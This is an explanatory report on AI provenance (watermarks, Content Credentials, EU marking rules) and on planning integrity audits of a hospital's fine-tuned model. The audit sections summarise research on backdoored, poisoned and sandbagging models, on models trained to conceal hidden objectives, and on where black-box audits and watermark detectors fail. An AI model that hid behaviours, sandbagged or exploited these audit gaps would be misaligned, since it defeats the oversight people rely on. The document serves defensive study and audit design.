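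Most people see images on social media, so credentials help these viewers only if the platforms read and display them. In March 2026, the publication Indicator tested whether platforms do this. IPTC, the organisation behind a widely used photo metadata standard, summarises the results.

LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube correctly labelled all the images and videos from OpenAI's models. LinkedIn also recognised everything from Google but nothing from Meta, which marks its images with IPTC metadata instead of a C2PA manifest. Pinterest recognised Meta's images but missed Google's, because Google and OpenAI use different versions of the C2PA standard. Instagram labelled some of Meta's images but doesn't appear to read C2PA manifests.

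The test measured whether platforms label content, not whether they preserve the manifest. A platform could read a manifest, display a label and then delete the manifest from the copy that users download. IPTC gives no figures on how often this happens. From January 2027, a California law will require large platforms to keep such data where technically feasible and to let users inspect it.

### How a secret key marks text

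Text pasted from a chat window can't carry metadata, so a provider has to mark the words themselves. With a watermark, the serving software calculates the seed for its random choices from a secret key and the last few tokens, as Raschka describes:

seed = H(secret key, last few tokens)

In a simple version, the seed gives every candidate token a score of 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the software favours candidates that score 1. Anyone with the key can recalculate the scores and count the tokens that scored 1. These make up about half of ordinary text and a larger share of marked text.

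KGW, an early watermark of this kind, raises the probability of a "green list" of favoured tokens at each step. *XMark* (2026) notes that a shorter green list makes the mark easier to detect but usually worsens the writing. Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text changes only the source of the randomness used to choose words. It scores each candidate word based on the preceding text, so "overcast" might score 1 after one phrase and 0 after another. Over many sentences, the model therefore uses the word as often as before.

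Anthropic chose a version of SynthID-Text for its Claude models. Its *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) cites a test in which Google DeepMind served watermarked answers to some Gemini users and found no significant difference in how users rated the answers.

The detector compares the number of hits h with the number expected by chance. If the text has n tokens and the chance of a hit is p, the score is:

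z = (h − np) / √(np(1 − p))

Suppose a text of 200 tokens contains 130 hits and p is 50%. Chance alone would give about 100 hits, with a standard deviation of √50, or 7.07. The score is 30 ÷ 7.07, or about 4.2 standard deviations above expectation. An unmarked text would score this high about once in 75,000 tries. That is strong evidence about a single document, but a detector that used this score as its threshold would still falsely flag about 13 of every million human texts.

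Short texts give much weaker evidence. If 65% of tokens are hits, as in this example, a 40-token text contains 26 hits and scores only 1.9. About 4% of unmarked texts would score at least that high.

Predictable text has a similar effect. After "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia", the model has to write "Mathematica" regardless of the key. If half of the 200 tokens were forced in this way, those 100 would produce hits only at the chance rate. The expected total would fall to 115 hits and the score to 2.1. Code and factual passages therefore carry a weaker mark than essays.

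Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) raised the concern that press releases written by people could carry an AI watermark because Claude had cleaned up or translated them. The concern is right for translations, since Claude chooses every word. After light proofreading, the text may contain too few of Claude's words for the watermark to be detected.

### How often text detectors are right

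Anthropic has published no error rates for its watermark, so the evidence comes from researchers' tests of similar ones. *ByteMark* (2026) tested watermarks by randomly deleting about 15% of the words from marked texts and, separately, inserting random tokens equal to 15% of the text's length. KGW, SynthID and EXP all kept an AUC above 0.95, but detection of ITS degraded more.

Paraphrasing damages text watermarks more than scattered edits do. Detectors designed to handle paraphrasing give the best results. For example, the detector in *Stability-Aware Feature Design for Robust Watermark Detection in Machine-Generated Text* (2026) had an AUC of 0.954 after one or two paraphrases and 0.906 after several different models had paraphrased the text in turn.

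However, a detector used in a plagiarism hearing or a court has to work at one fixed threshold with very few false alarms. *ByteMark* cautions that a detector whose threshold was set on unedited text may catch fewer edited texts than these AUCs suggest.

*AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness* (2026) reports much worse results from a test of that kind. Before any editing, the detectors found only 30% of texts marked with KGW and 17% of those marked with Unigram. After paraphrasing, they found none of these texts, and they detected SynthID in only one of the 59 texts where they had first found it. The samples were small and the initial detection rates unusually low, so these numbers probably don't represent watermarks in general. The paper also quotes 2025 results in which SynthID's true positive rate was about 50% after paraphrasing and 23% after translation. Even at those rates,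 an honest user's ordinary rewriting can erase the evidence.

In the same study, a detector wrongly flagged a standard typing-test sentence that a person had written. A single sentence contains too few word choices to determine its origin, so a well-designed detector would return no result.

Some detectors test several alignments or parts of the text and keep the highest score to recover a damaged mark. *AliMark* (2026) does this for a watermark built into whole sentences. Each additional attempt makes unmarked text more likely to score well by chance, so the threshold has to rise. If a watermark encodes a message, such as an identification number, the decoder may also extract a message from text that never contained one.

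### Watermarks in images

An image watermark makes small changes to the picture that people don't notice but a decoder can read. An image contains far more data than a paragraph, which leaves more room for the watermark. Young and colleagues consider image, audio and video watermarks more reliable than text ones, though they expect skilled attackers to be able to remove even the best watermarks.

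Watermark detectors can wrongly flag unmarked images more often than their developers intend. *Latent Watermarks under Generative Editing* (2026) used 100 unmarked images to set detection thresholds for seven image watermarks, with a target false positive rate of 1%, then tested the thresholds on 500 other unmarked images. Two watermarks stayed at about 1%, but the other five had rates of 1.7% to 3.4%. With only 100 images, a 1% threshold depends almost entirely on the one or two highest scores. A company that promises one false positive in a million would need to test far more images or have a sound mathematical basis for the figure.

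### Origin, alteration and truth

People often treat a successful check as proof that an output is genuine, but "genuine" can mean that the output came from a particular system, that nobody has altered it since, or that what it says is true.

| What the recipient finds | Did it come from this system? | Is it unaltered? | Is it true? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A valid Content Credential with a matching hash | Yes, if the signer is honest and its key is safe | Yes, since signing | Not shown |
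| A watermark that leads to a stored manifest with a matching hash | Yes, on the same conditions | Yes, since signing | Not shown |
| A watermark alone | Probably, at least in part | Not shown | Not shown |
| No credential and no watermark | Not shown | Not shown | Not shown |

Watermarks are designed to survive editing, so they can't show that a text is unaltered. If someone deletes the word "not" from a 500-word answer, the meaning may reverse while the detector's score barely changes. A response signed by attested hardware would fail verification after the same edit. Anthropic says its watermark can't distinguish text Claude wrote from text Claude heavily edited. The detector also can't recognise text from another company's AI, which would use a different key, so a negative result doesn't mean a person wrote the text.

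None of the checks in the table tests whether the content is true. If a model invents a court case, the provider's signature on the answer will still be valid.

### The EU's marking duty

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires providers to mark AI-generated or manipulated audio, images, video and text in a machine-readable format, so that software can detect their origin. The marking must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as is technically feasible.

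The duty applies from 2 August 2026 to systems placed on the market on or after that date. In July 2026, the EU amended the rules through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026). The amended rules give providers of systems placed on the market before 2 August until 2 December 2026 to comply, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026). Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

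The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) sets out one way to comply. Providers who sign it must normally use both signed, timestamped metadata and an invisible watermark. Free-form text needs only the watermark because it can't carry metadata, and text shorter than 200 tokens (roughly 150 words) is exempt. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*, reports that the drafters discussed this limit with major providers, and that one of the drafting chairs believes watermarking harms quality only below that length. The Code states that detection may be less reliable for free-form text, so it lets providers restrict the detector to verified experts.

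Providers don't have to follow the Code, but they must still meet the Act's requirements. Loyens & Loeff's *AI Act Transparency Obligations* (2026) explains that providers who choose another method must be able to show that it complies. Companies that use AI to publish deepfakes, or certain texts on matters of public interest, have a separate duty to tell their audience that AI was used.

A recipient's main practical difficulty is knowing which provider's detector to try, since each provider has its own key. Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026) reports that signatories must make their watermark detectors work together by 2 February 2027, for example through a shared service or a public marker in the content that identifies the right detector. Providers must generally offer detection for free, although smaller ones may charge heavy users.

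## Designing and running an integrity audit

An integrity audit uses the checks from earlier sections to test what a developer or supplier claims about its system. Even a good check can give a misleading result if the auditor runs it on the wrong copy of the model, or decides what counts as a failure after seeing the results. Auditors therefore need to settle most of the plan before they run any checks.

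Suppose a hospital wants a model that drafts discharge summaries from patients' notes. A supplier has fine-tuned an open-weight model on 20,000 example summaries and offers to run it on its own servers. Contractors wrote some of the examples, and another model generated the rest. Before signing, the hospital hires an outside auditor.

### Replacing promises with testable claims

An auditor can't test a supplier's claim that its model is "secure and trustworthy", so they ask for specific claims. Each of these needs a check that would probably give a different result if the claim were false.

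| What the supplier claims | Check | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| It started from the base developer's published weights | Verify the developer's signature on the base model, then repeat the fine-tuning from it | The base model may contain a backdoor |
| It fine-tuned on the 20,000 listed examples and nothing else | Repeat the fine-tuning and compare the weights | The examples may contain planted content |
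| The examples contain no planted content | Review the records of who or what wrote each one, run filters and read a sample | Poisoned examples can look harmless |
| The fine-tuned model has no hidden behaviour | Compare it with the base model, search for triggers and test its summaries | Nobody may have tried the right trigger |
| The files contain no malicious code | Require safetensors files for the weights, scan everything else and pin every software package | A new kind of attack may get past the scanner |
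| Every answer comes from the approved model and system prompt | Attest the servers, or recompute a random sample of answers | The supplier could attack its own hardware, or swap a few answers outside the sample |
| Nobody alters a summary after the model writes it | Sign each summary and verify it in the patient's record | The summary may have been wrong from the start |

Repeating the fine-tuning is realistic here if the supplier used deterministic software and kept its settings, because training on 20,000 examples takes little time. The base model is harder to check because its developer published the weights but not the training data, so neither the supplier nor the auditor can find out what data it was trained on. The hospital has to accept that risk or choose a base model with public training data.

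### Choosing an attacker and an accident

An audit plan has to state which attackers it assumes, because an audit that would catch a careless contractor might do nothing to stop a foreign intelligence agency. Banerjee and Aarne propose three levels of integrity protection, each defined by the attackers it should stop. The numbering follows RAND's existing security levels.

| Proposed level | Attackers | People | Budget |
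|---|---|---|---|
| SL3 | Leading criminal hackers, well-funded terrorist groups, disgruntled employees | About 10 | Up to $1 million |
| SL4 | State-sponsored groups and many foreign intelligence agencies, in their standard operations | About 100, for a year | Up to $10 million |
| SL5 | The most capable states, in their top-priority operations | About 1,000, for several years | Close to $1 billion |

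Banerjee and Aarne want NIST to turn these levels into a voluntary standard. They list what it should cover, including records of where data came from, approval of changes by more than one person, and a way to prove to users which model and system prompt they are using. But they don't say which measures belong to which level, so an auditor couldn't yet certify that a company meets a given level. They also expect SL4 and SL5 to need more research before anyone can implement them.

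The hospital's auditor might assume attackers at the SL3 level, such as a resentful employee of the supplier, a dishonest contractor who writes training examples, or a criminal who replaces a file on a download site. Banerjee and Aarne think criminals are unlikely to tamper with leading models, because theft and ransomware pay better. That argument doesn't apply to malicious code in a model file, because the code could install ransomware on a hospital's computers.

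The plan should also cover likely accidents, such as an engineer uploading last month's weights. Accidents aren't hidden deliberately, but they can happen in parts of the system that an auditor looking for attackers would ignore. For example, Anthropic's faults in 2025 came from how requests were routed and tokens were chosen, not from changes to the weights.

### Deciding what to examine

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) warns of "abstraction errors", in which an auditor is right about the part of a company they examined but wrong about the company as a whole. This can happen when a company shows auditors its safest product but runs riskier versions for particular customers, or when it changes a filter or system prompt after the test. Components that are safe on their own can also be unsafe together. A company may protect its public service well but leave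 the servers that store its model weights exposed.

They wrote about the largest AI companies, but the hospital has the same problem on a smaller scale. The supplier could give the auditor its standard model and later give the hospital a version with extra fine-tuning. To guard against this, the auditor lists everything that can affect a summary and records the hash of each file. The list includes the base and fine-tuned weights, the configuration files, the chat template, the system prompt, the filters and the serving software.

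The scope should also include the update procedure, because anyone who can push an update can replace everything else on the list. The auditor should name anything left out, such as the hospital's own records system, in the final report.

### How much access to ask for

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes several kinds of access. With black-box access, auditors can only send inputs and read the outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as token probabilities. White-box access covers the weights, activations and gradients, and lets auditors fine-tune the model. "Outside-the-box" access covers material about the model, including its training data, code, documentation and the developer's own test results. Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to interview staff, since practice can differ from written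 policy.

Casper and colleagues argue that black-box access is not enough for a rigorous audit. There are too many possible inputs to try them all, so the auditor has to guess which ones matter, and black-box tests have proved unreliable at finding backdoors. The auditor also can't examine the parts of a system separately. If an output filter blocks a bad answer, the auditor may never learn that the model produced it. And a developer who knows the questions in advance can train the model to answer them well without fixing the underlying fault.

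An auditor with access to a model's weights can use gradients to search for inputs that cause failures, or fine-tune the model to see whether hidden abilities reappear. Casper and colleagues give the example of a model that might tailor its answers to a user's politics. An auditor who can only ask the model questions has to look for signs of this in its answers, but one who can see the activations can train a probe to tell conservative users from liberal ones. If the probe can't do it, that is better evidence than the answers alone that the model treats both groups alike, although the auditor may have built a poor probe.

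With the training data, auditors can look for poisoning directly and trace a fault to its source. The developer's own test results help them concentrate on what the developer didn't test.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) is more favourable to black-box access, arguing that it provides concrete evidence of how a particular system behaves, works for any type of model, and carries fewer risks than deeper access. The paper treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit and leaves open when auditors need more. This is compatible with the position of Casper and colleagues, who also want auditors to be able to query the model.

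Developers object to deeper access mainly because auditors might leak their weights or trade secrets. Leaked weights could also help people misuse the model. Casper and colleagues quote Google's claim, made while lobbying the EU in 2021, that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to its source code. Google's example was testing inputs and outputs. The claim is plausible for ordinary performance but weak for backdoors, which ordinary tests rarely trigger.

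Casper and colleagues suggest several ways to reduce the risk of leaks:

- The developer can run the auditor's analysis on its own servers, so that the weights never leave them. The auditor can write and debug the analysis on a mock model first.
- The auditor can work in a secure room on the developer's premises. The International Atomic Energy Agency already sends more than 300 inspectors to nuclear sites.
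- Contracts and laws can punish leaks and forbid conflicts of interest, as they do for financial auditors.

They add that a developer's own employees may be a greater risk than auditors, since rival companies regularly try to recruit them. But the first safeguard isn't fully worked out. Some results that look harmless, such as the products of weights and activations, could let an auditor reconstruct the weights. Building an interface that is both flexible and secure remains a research problem.

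In the hospital's case, secrecy is a weak reason to refuse access to the base model, whose weights are already public. The supplier may have better reasons to protect its fine-tuning data, especially if the examples come from real patients' notes. The auditor could read the examples on the supplier's premises and take away only hashes and their own notes.

### What blind exercises have found

Researchers can measure how much access matters by giving auditors a model with a planted flaw without telling them what the flaw is. Later exercises followed the design of *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025). In that study, one team trained a language model to exploit known errors in the program that scored its answers, and to conceal that it was doing so. Four other teams then tried to find the hidden objective by talking to the model, analysing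 its internal calculations and searching its training data.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) report in *AuditBench* that three of the four teams succeeded. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) reports that success relied heavily on samples of the training data, and that the team without access to it failed. A single failure can't prove that the missing data was the cause, because teams also differ in skill and luck, but it is a good reason for the hospital's auditor to ask for the fine-tuning examples.

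The UK AI Security Institute and its partners made the task harder by including sound models. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) studied sandbagging, where a model does worse on a test than it could. One team prepared five models. Two did badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password, which made them much like backdoored models. The other three were sound, but the team gave some models odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to mislead the auditors.

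The auditors had 160 person-hours and the weights of five models to work out which were sandbagging, but at first they weren't allowed to train the models. They classified only one correctly, missing one sandbagging model and flagging all three sound ones. They then got another 80 hours and permission to fine-tune, and classified two correctly.

Fine-tuning on a single correct answer restored the full performance of both sandbagging models. But it also improved some of the sound models, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging. Probes on the models' activations correctly flagged one of the sandbagging models, but the odd habits also triggered them, so the auditors got false alarms even with access to the weights. Taylor and colleagues caution that ten models, including five from an earlier practice round, and one team of auditors are too few to estimate how often such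 methods work.

Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human auditors with an AI agent so they could repeat the exercise many times. They trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They also trained the models not to admit to these behaviours. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, making ten guesses each time. An investigation counted as successful if any guess was right.

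The table shows how often the agent succeeded with some of the tools. In the three best methods, a second model wrote many varied prompts for the agent.

| Tool added to ordinary conversation | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Having the model continue plain text, outside a conversation | 58.0% |
| Having the model write the user's messages | 53.2% |
| Supplying the first words of the model's answer | 51.6% |
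| Reading reports from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| Changing the activations to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

The three best tools used only the model's inputs and outputs, which suggests that deeper access doesn't always help more. The tools that used the weights gave the agent a lot of information that it often failed to interpret. Success also depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the models. The average success rate across all the tools was 51.3% for the easiest group of models and 22.2% for the hardest.

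The experiment doesn't show that questions are enough for an integrity audit. Several of the behaviours, such as flattery, appear in ordinary conversations, whereas a backdoor with a secret trigger stays hidden until someone uses the trigger. Every model also had a planted behaviour, and the agent knew this, so the researchers couldn't measure false alarms, which Taylor and colleagues did measure. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) found that five question-based techniques never exposed a model's hidden loyalty to one person unless the auditors already knew who that person was.

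Asking the model questions is a sensible way for the hospital to look for faults that would affect many patients' summaries. The auditor should also ask for the weights and data, because questions are poorly suited to finding a fault that somebody designed to appear rarely.

### Choosing sample sizes

The formula for sampling training steps assumes that a check recognises every bad item it examines. If it recognises only a fraction d of them, and a fraction f of all items is bad, the chance of catching at least one in a random sample of n items is:

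P = 1 − (1 − f × d)ⁿ

Suppose the hospital's auditor wants a 95% chance of catching a supplier that sends 1% of requests to a cheaper model. If the check always detected a substituted answer, the auditor would need to recompute 299 answers. If it detected 60% of substituted answers, the auditor would need to recompute about 500.

As in a replay of training, the supplier should hand over a hash of its complete request log before the auditor draws the sample. The auditor should also check where problems are more likely, such as the first day after each update or all the work of a contractor who joined late. These results should be reported separately, because a sample of suspicious items can't show how common a problem is in the whole system.

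### Fixing the pass marks beforehand

Some pass marks are simple. If a file's hash doesn't match, the purchase stops until somebody explains why. Statistical tests need more thought, because running many of them makes a false alarm likely. If an auditor runs 20 independent tests on a sound system, each with a false positive rate of 2%, the chance of at least one false alarm is:

1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 33%

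The audit plan has to specify what happens after a test flags a possible problem, for example repeating the test with new prompts and then running a different kind of test. If the auditor chooses the follow-up after seeing the result, they may keep testing a supplier they distrust until something fails, or keep retesting one they like until it passes.

Taylor and colleagues set their rules in advance. To win, the auditors had to be at least 90% confident that each sandbagging model was sandbagging, and no more than 50% confident that any sound model was. They also had to support each accusation with evidence that a referee rated at least four out of seven for clarity. The hospital's auditor could adopt a similar rule about evidence, because a suspicion score that nobody can explain is a poor reason to reject a supplier.

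The rules should also cover incomplete tests. If a scanner can't read a file, the auditor should record the file as unchecked, not as passed.

### Testing the tests

Auditors can test how well a check works by planting known problems and counting how many it catches. Banerjee and Aarne recommend this for data filters and call it canary testing. If a filter misses samples it should catch, someone may have tampered with it or replaced it with a worse one.

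The same idea works for the other checks in the hospital's audit. The auditor can change one byte in a copy of the weights and see whether the server still loads it. They can add marked examples to a copy of the training data, or have the supplier answer some test requests with an older version of the model. To test the backdoor search, they can fine-tune a few copies of the model to write a harmless phrase in response to a made-up word. The people running the checks shouldn't know which items the auditor planted, or they may look harder than usual.

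These trials test the staff as well as the software. A hash check may correctly report a mismatch, but staff may not read the report, or an engineer may be able to override the warning and load the file.

The auditor has to plant enough items for the result to mean something. If a check catches all n planted items, the lowest catch rate that is still consistent with this result, at 95% confidence, is:

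r = 0.05^(1/n)

If a check catches all 20 test items, the auditor can conclude with 95% confidence only that its catch rate is at least 86%, so it could still miss about one item in seven. With the same confidence, the auditor needs 59 items, all caught, to show a catch rate of at least 95%, and 299 to show at least 99%.

They also need sound items, because a check that flags everything will catch every planted problem. To show with the same confidence that the false positive rate is below 2%, they need to run the check on 149 sound items and get no false alarms. Some of these items should look odd, like the sound models with strange habits in Taylor and colleagues' exercise.

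The planted items can only represent attacks the auditor already knows about. The filters that Draganov and colleagues tested caught every example with a conspicuous trigger word but less than 6% of the examples from Phantom Transfer, an attack the researchers designed themselves. An auditor who had planted only conspicuous examples would have reported a catch rate of 100%. The audit report should therefore give a separate catch rate for each kind of planted item.

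### What a flag or a clean result means

Suppose 10 models out of 10,000 are compromised, and a scanner has a true positive rate of 95% and a false positive rate of 2%. If somebody scans all 10,000, the results are:

Compromised models flagged: 10 × 0.95 = 9.5

Sound models flagged: 9,990 × 0.02 = 199.8

Compromised models as a share of all those flagged: 9.5 ÷ 209.3 ≈ 4.5%

The scanner flags about 209 models, of which 9 or 10 are compromised. A flag raises the chance that a model is compromised from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 22. That justifies further investigation, but an auditor who accused every supplier with a flagged model would be wrong about 95% of the time.

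If a second scanner had the same error rates and made independent mistakes, it would flag about nine compromised models and four sound ones out of the 209, so most of its flags would be correct.

The scanner clears about 9,791 models, of which an average of 0.5 are compromised. A clean result therefore lowers the chance that a model is compromised from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 20,000. Most of this low figure comes from the assumption that compromised models were rare to begin with, since the scanner itself divides the odds by about 20.

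A clean result is evidence only against the kinds of attack the scanner can detect. If the scanner's true positive rate for a new kind of backdoor is 10%, a clean result lowers the chance of such a backdoor only slightly, from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 1,090. Before relying on a clean result, the hospital should ask which attacks the auditor used to measure the scanner's true positive rate.

The rate of 1 in 1,000 is also only an assumption, and published figures are little help. The Australian Signals Directorate (2025) cited research in which around 25% of organisations had been victims of AI data poisoning. In March 2026, the directorate's Australian Cyber Security Centre updated the guidance and replaced the percentage with "several". Even a reliable figure of this kind would give the share of organisations affected, but the hospital needs the share of models poisoned. An auditor can avoid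 the problem by reporting how much the test changes the odds and letting readers supply their own starting odds.

### Keeping the evidence

Another auditor should be able to repeat the work and reach the same result, so the hospital's auditor keeps the hashes of everything they tested, the version and settings of each tool, the random numbers used to choose the sample, the raw results and the list of planted items. They should sign and date the plan before testing starts, and record any later departure from it and the reason. After the audit, they have to remove every planted item and confirm this by comparing hashes with those of the originals.

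The supplier should also keep records. Banerjee and Aarne recommend logging who approved each deployment, which tests they ran and how they intended the model to behave. The Australian Cyber Security Centre advises organisations to keep a registry of the model versions they have verified, tested and approved. If the hospital sees a strange summary, it can use the registry to find out which version produced it.

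The reference material needs protection too. The hospital might save a set of approved summaries and compare the model's new summaries with them each month. The Australian Cyber Security Centre points out that such a comparison is invalid if somebody has also tampered with the reference data.

### Wording the conclusion

The conclusion should go no further than the checks did. For the hospital, it might read:

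> The auditor tested the files listed in Annex A, with the system prompt in Annex B, between 2 and 20 March. All the files matched the supplier's signed manifest. Repeating the fine-tuning on the listed data produced identical weights. The auditor searched for hidden behaviour and found none. In trials, the same search found 41 of 50 planted backdoors and raised no false alarms on 149 sound models. The auditor did not examine the base model's training data or consider attacks by foreign states. These findings no longer apply if the supplier changes any file in Annex A or the system prompt.

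An auditor can truthfully report that a search found no backdoors even if the model has one, but none of the auditor's checks could establish that the model has none. Including the trial results with this finding lets a reader judge how much to trust the search.

An audit's exclusions are easy to overlook when a company announces that it has passed. The auditor of Apple's Private Cloud Compute, for example, gave no opinion on the integrity of Apple's AI services. A hospital that saw only the word "audited" could assume that somebody had checked the model.

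Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks, because companies keep changing their models, software and settings. They want auditors to state the assumptions behind each conclusion, and the conclusion to expire automatically when one of those assumptions no longer holds. They also recommend continuous automated monitoring of the parts that change quickly, with a new review after each major release or serious incident. The hospital could automatically verify the hashes every day and repeat the behaviour tests after every update.

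Another concern is that some auditors depend for income on the companies they audit. The hospital reduces this problem by hiring the auditor itself. The supplier should still have a chance to correct factual errors in the draft, but it shouldn't be able to change the conclusions or prevent the hospital from seeing them.

### Levels of assurance and official guidance

Two audit reports can use similar wording even if the audits involved very different amounts of work. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how far readers can rely on an audit of a leading AI company.

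| Level | Duration | What the auditor can use | Can auditors do it yet? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Questions to several versions of the model, and a small amount of private information | Yes |
| AAL-2, moderate | At least several months | Some access to the model's internals, samples of training logs and data, and interviews with staff in several departments | Expected by mid-2026, if companies invested in it |
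| AAL-3, high | Several years | The weights of every model, detailed logs, and authority to investigate anything | No |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Full knowledge of the company's systems, hardware and management, to detect deliberate deception | No |

AAL-1 is the recommended starting point for all leading developers, and AAL-2 is a near-term goal for the most advanced. An AAL-1 auditor relies on the company's own statements about how it trained the model. An AAL-2 auditor sees some of the training data and logs, and uses a statistical signature to confirm that the deployed model is the one they tested. An AAL-1 audit could therefore easily miss poisoned data or a swapped model. Audits at both levels can find honest mistakes, but they are less likely to expose a company that is deliberately deceiving the auditor.

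The hospital's audit doesn't fit neatly on this scale. The auditor has the full weights and data, which is more access than AAL-2 requires, but examines only one product over a few weeks and learns little about the rest of the company.

Official guidance covers more of the supply chain than these proposals but gives less detail about testing. In October 2025, the Australian Signals Directorate recommended hashes and signatures for checking both data and models. Agencies from seven other countries, including the UK, the US and Japan, co-published the March 2026 version, which adds several recommendations. For example, organisations should approve each new model version separately before using it. They should also require an AI bill of materials from the start, a document the earlier version described mainly as an emerging aid.

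The agencies let each organisation decide which measures to adopt. They don't set sample sizes, error rates or pass marks, so two hospitals could both follow the guidance and run audits of very different quality. The other rules described earlier are narrower. Under the UK's voluntary code, developers should record where their data came from. The EU's marking duty is binding but covers only the origin of outputs.

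Brundage and colleagues think the risks in their proposal closely match those in broader laws and codes, such as California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. One of their four risk categories is information security, and their main examples of it are theft of a model and of user data. An auditor could examine theft thoroughly under that heading and say very little about tampering, so a buyer who cares about integrity should explicitly ask for the audit to cover it.

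The contract with the supplier is the best place to secure the access an audit needs. The Australian Cyber Security Centre suggests that customers include audit rights in their contracts with AI suppliers. A hospital, for example, could add the list of claims, the hashes of the approved files, a duty to announce every change, and the right to repeat any check after an update. Without these terms, the supplier could refuse to share its data and logs, and the auditor could do little more than ask the model questions.
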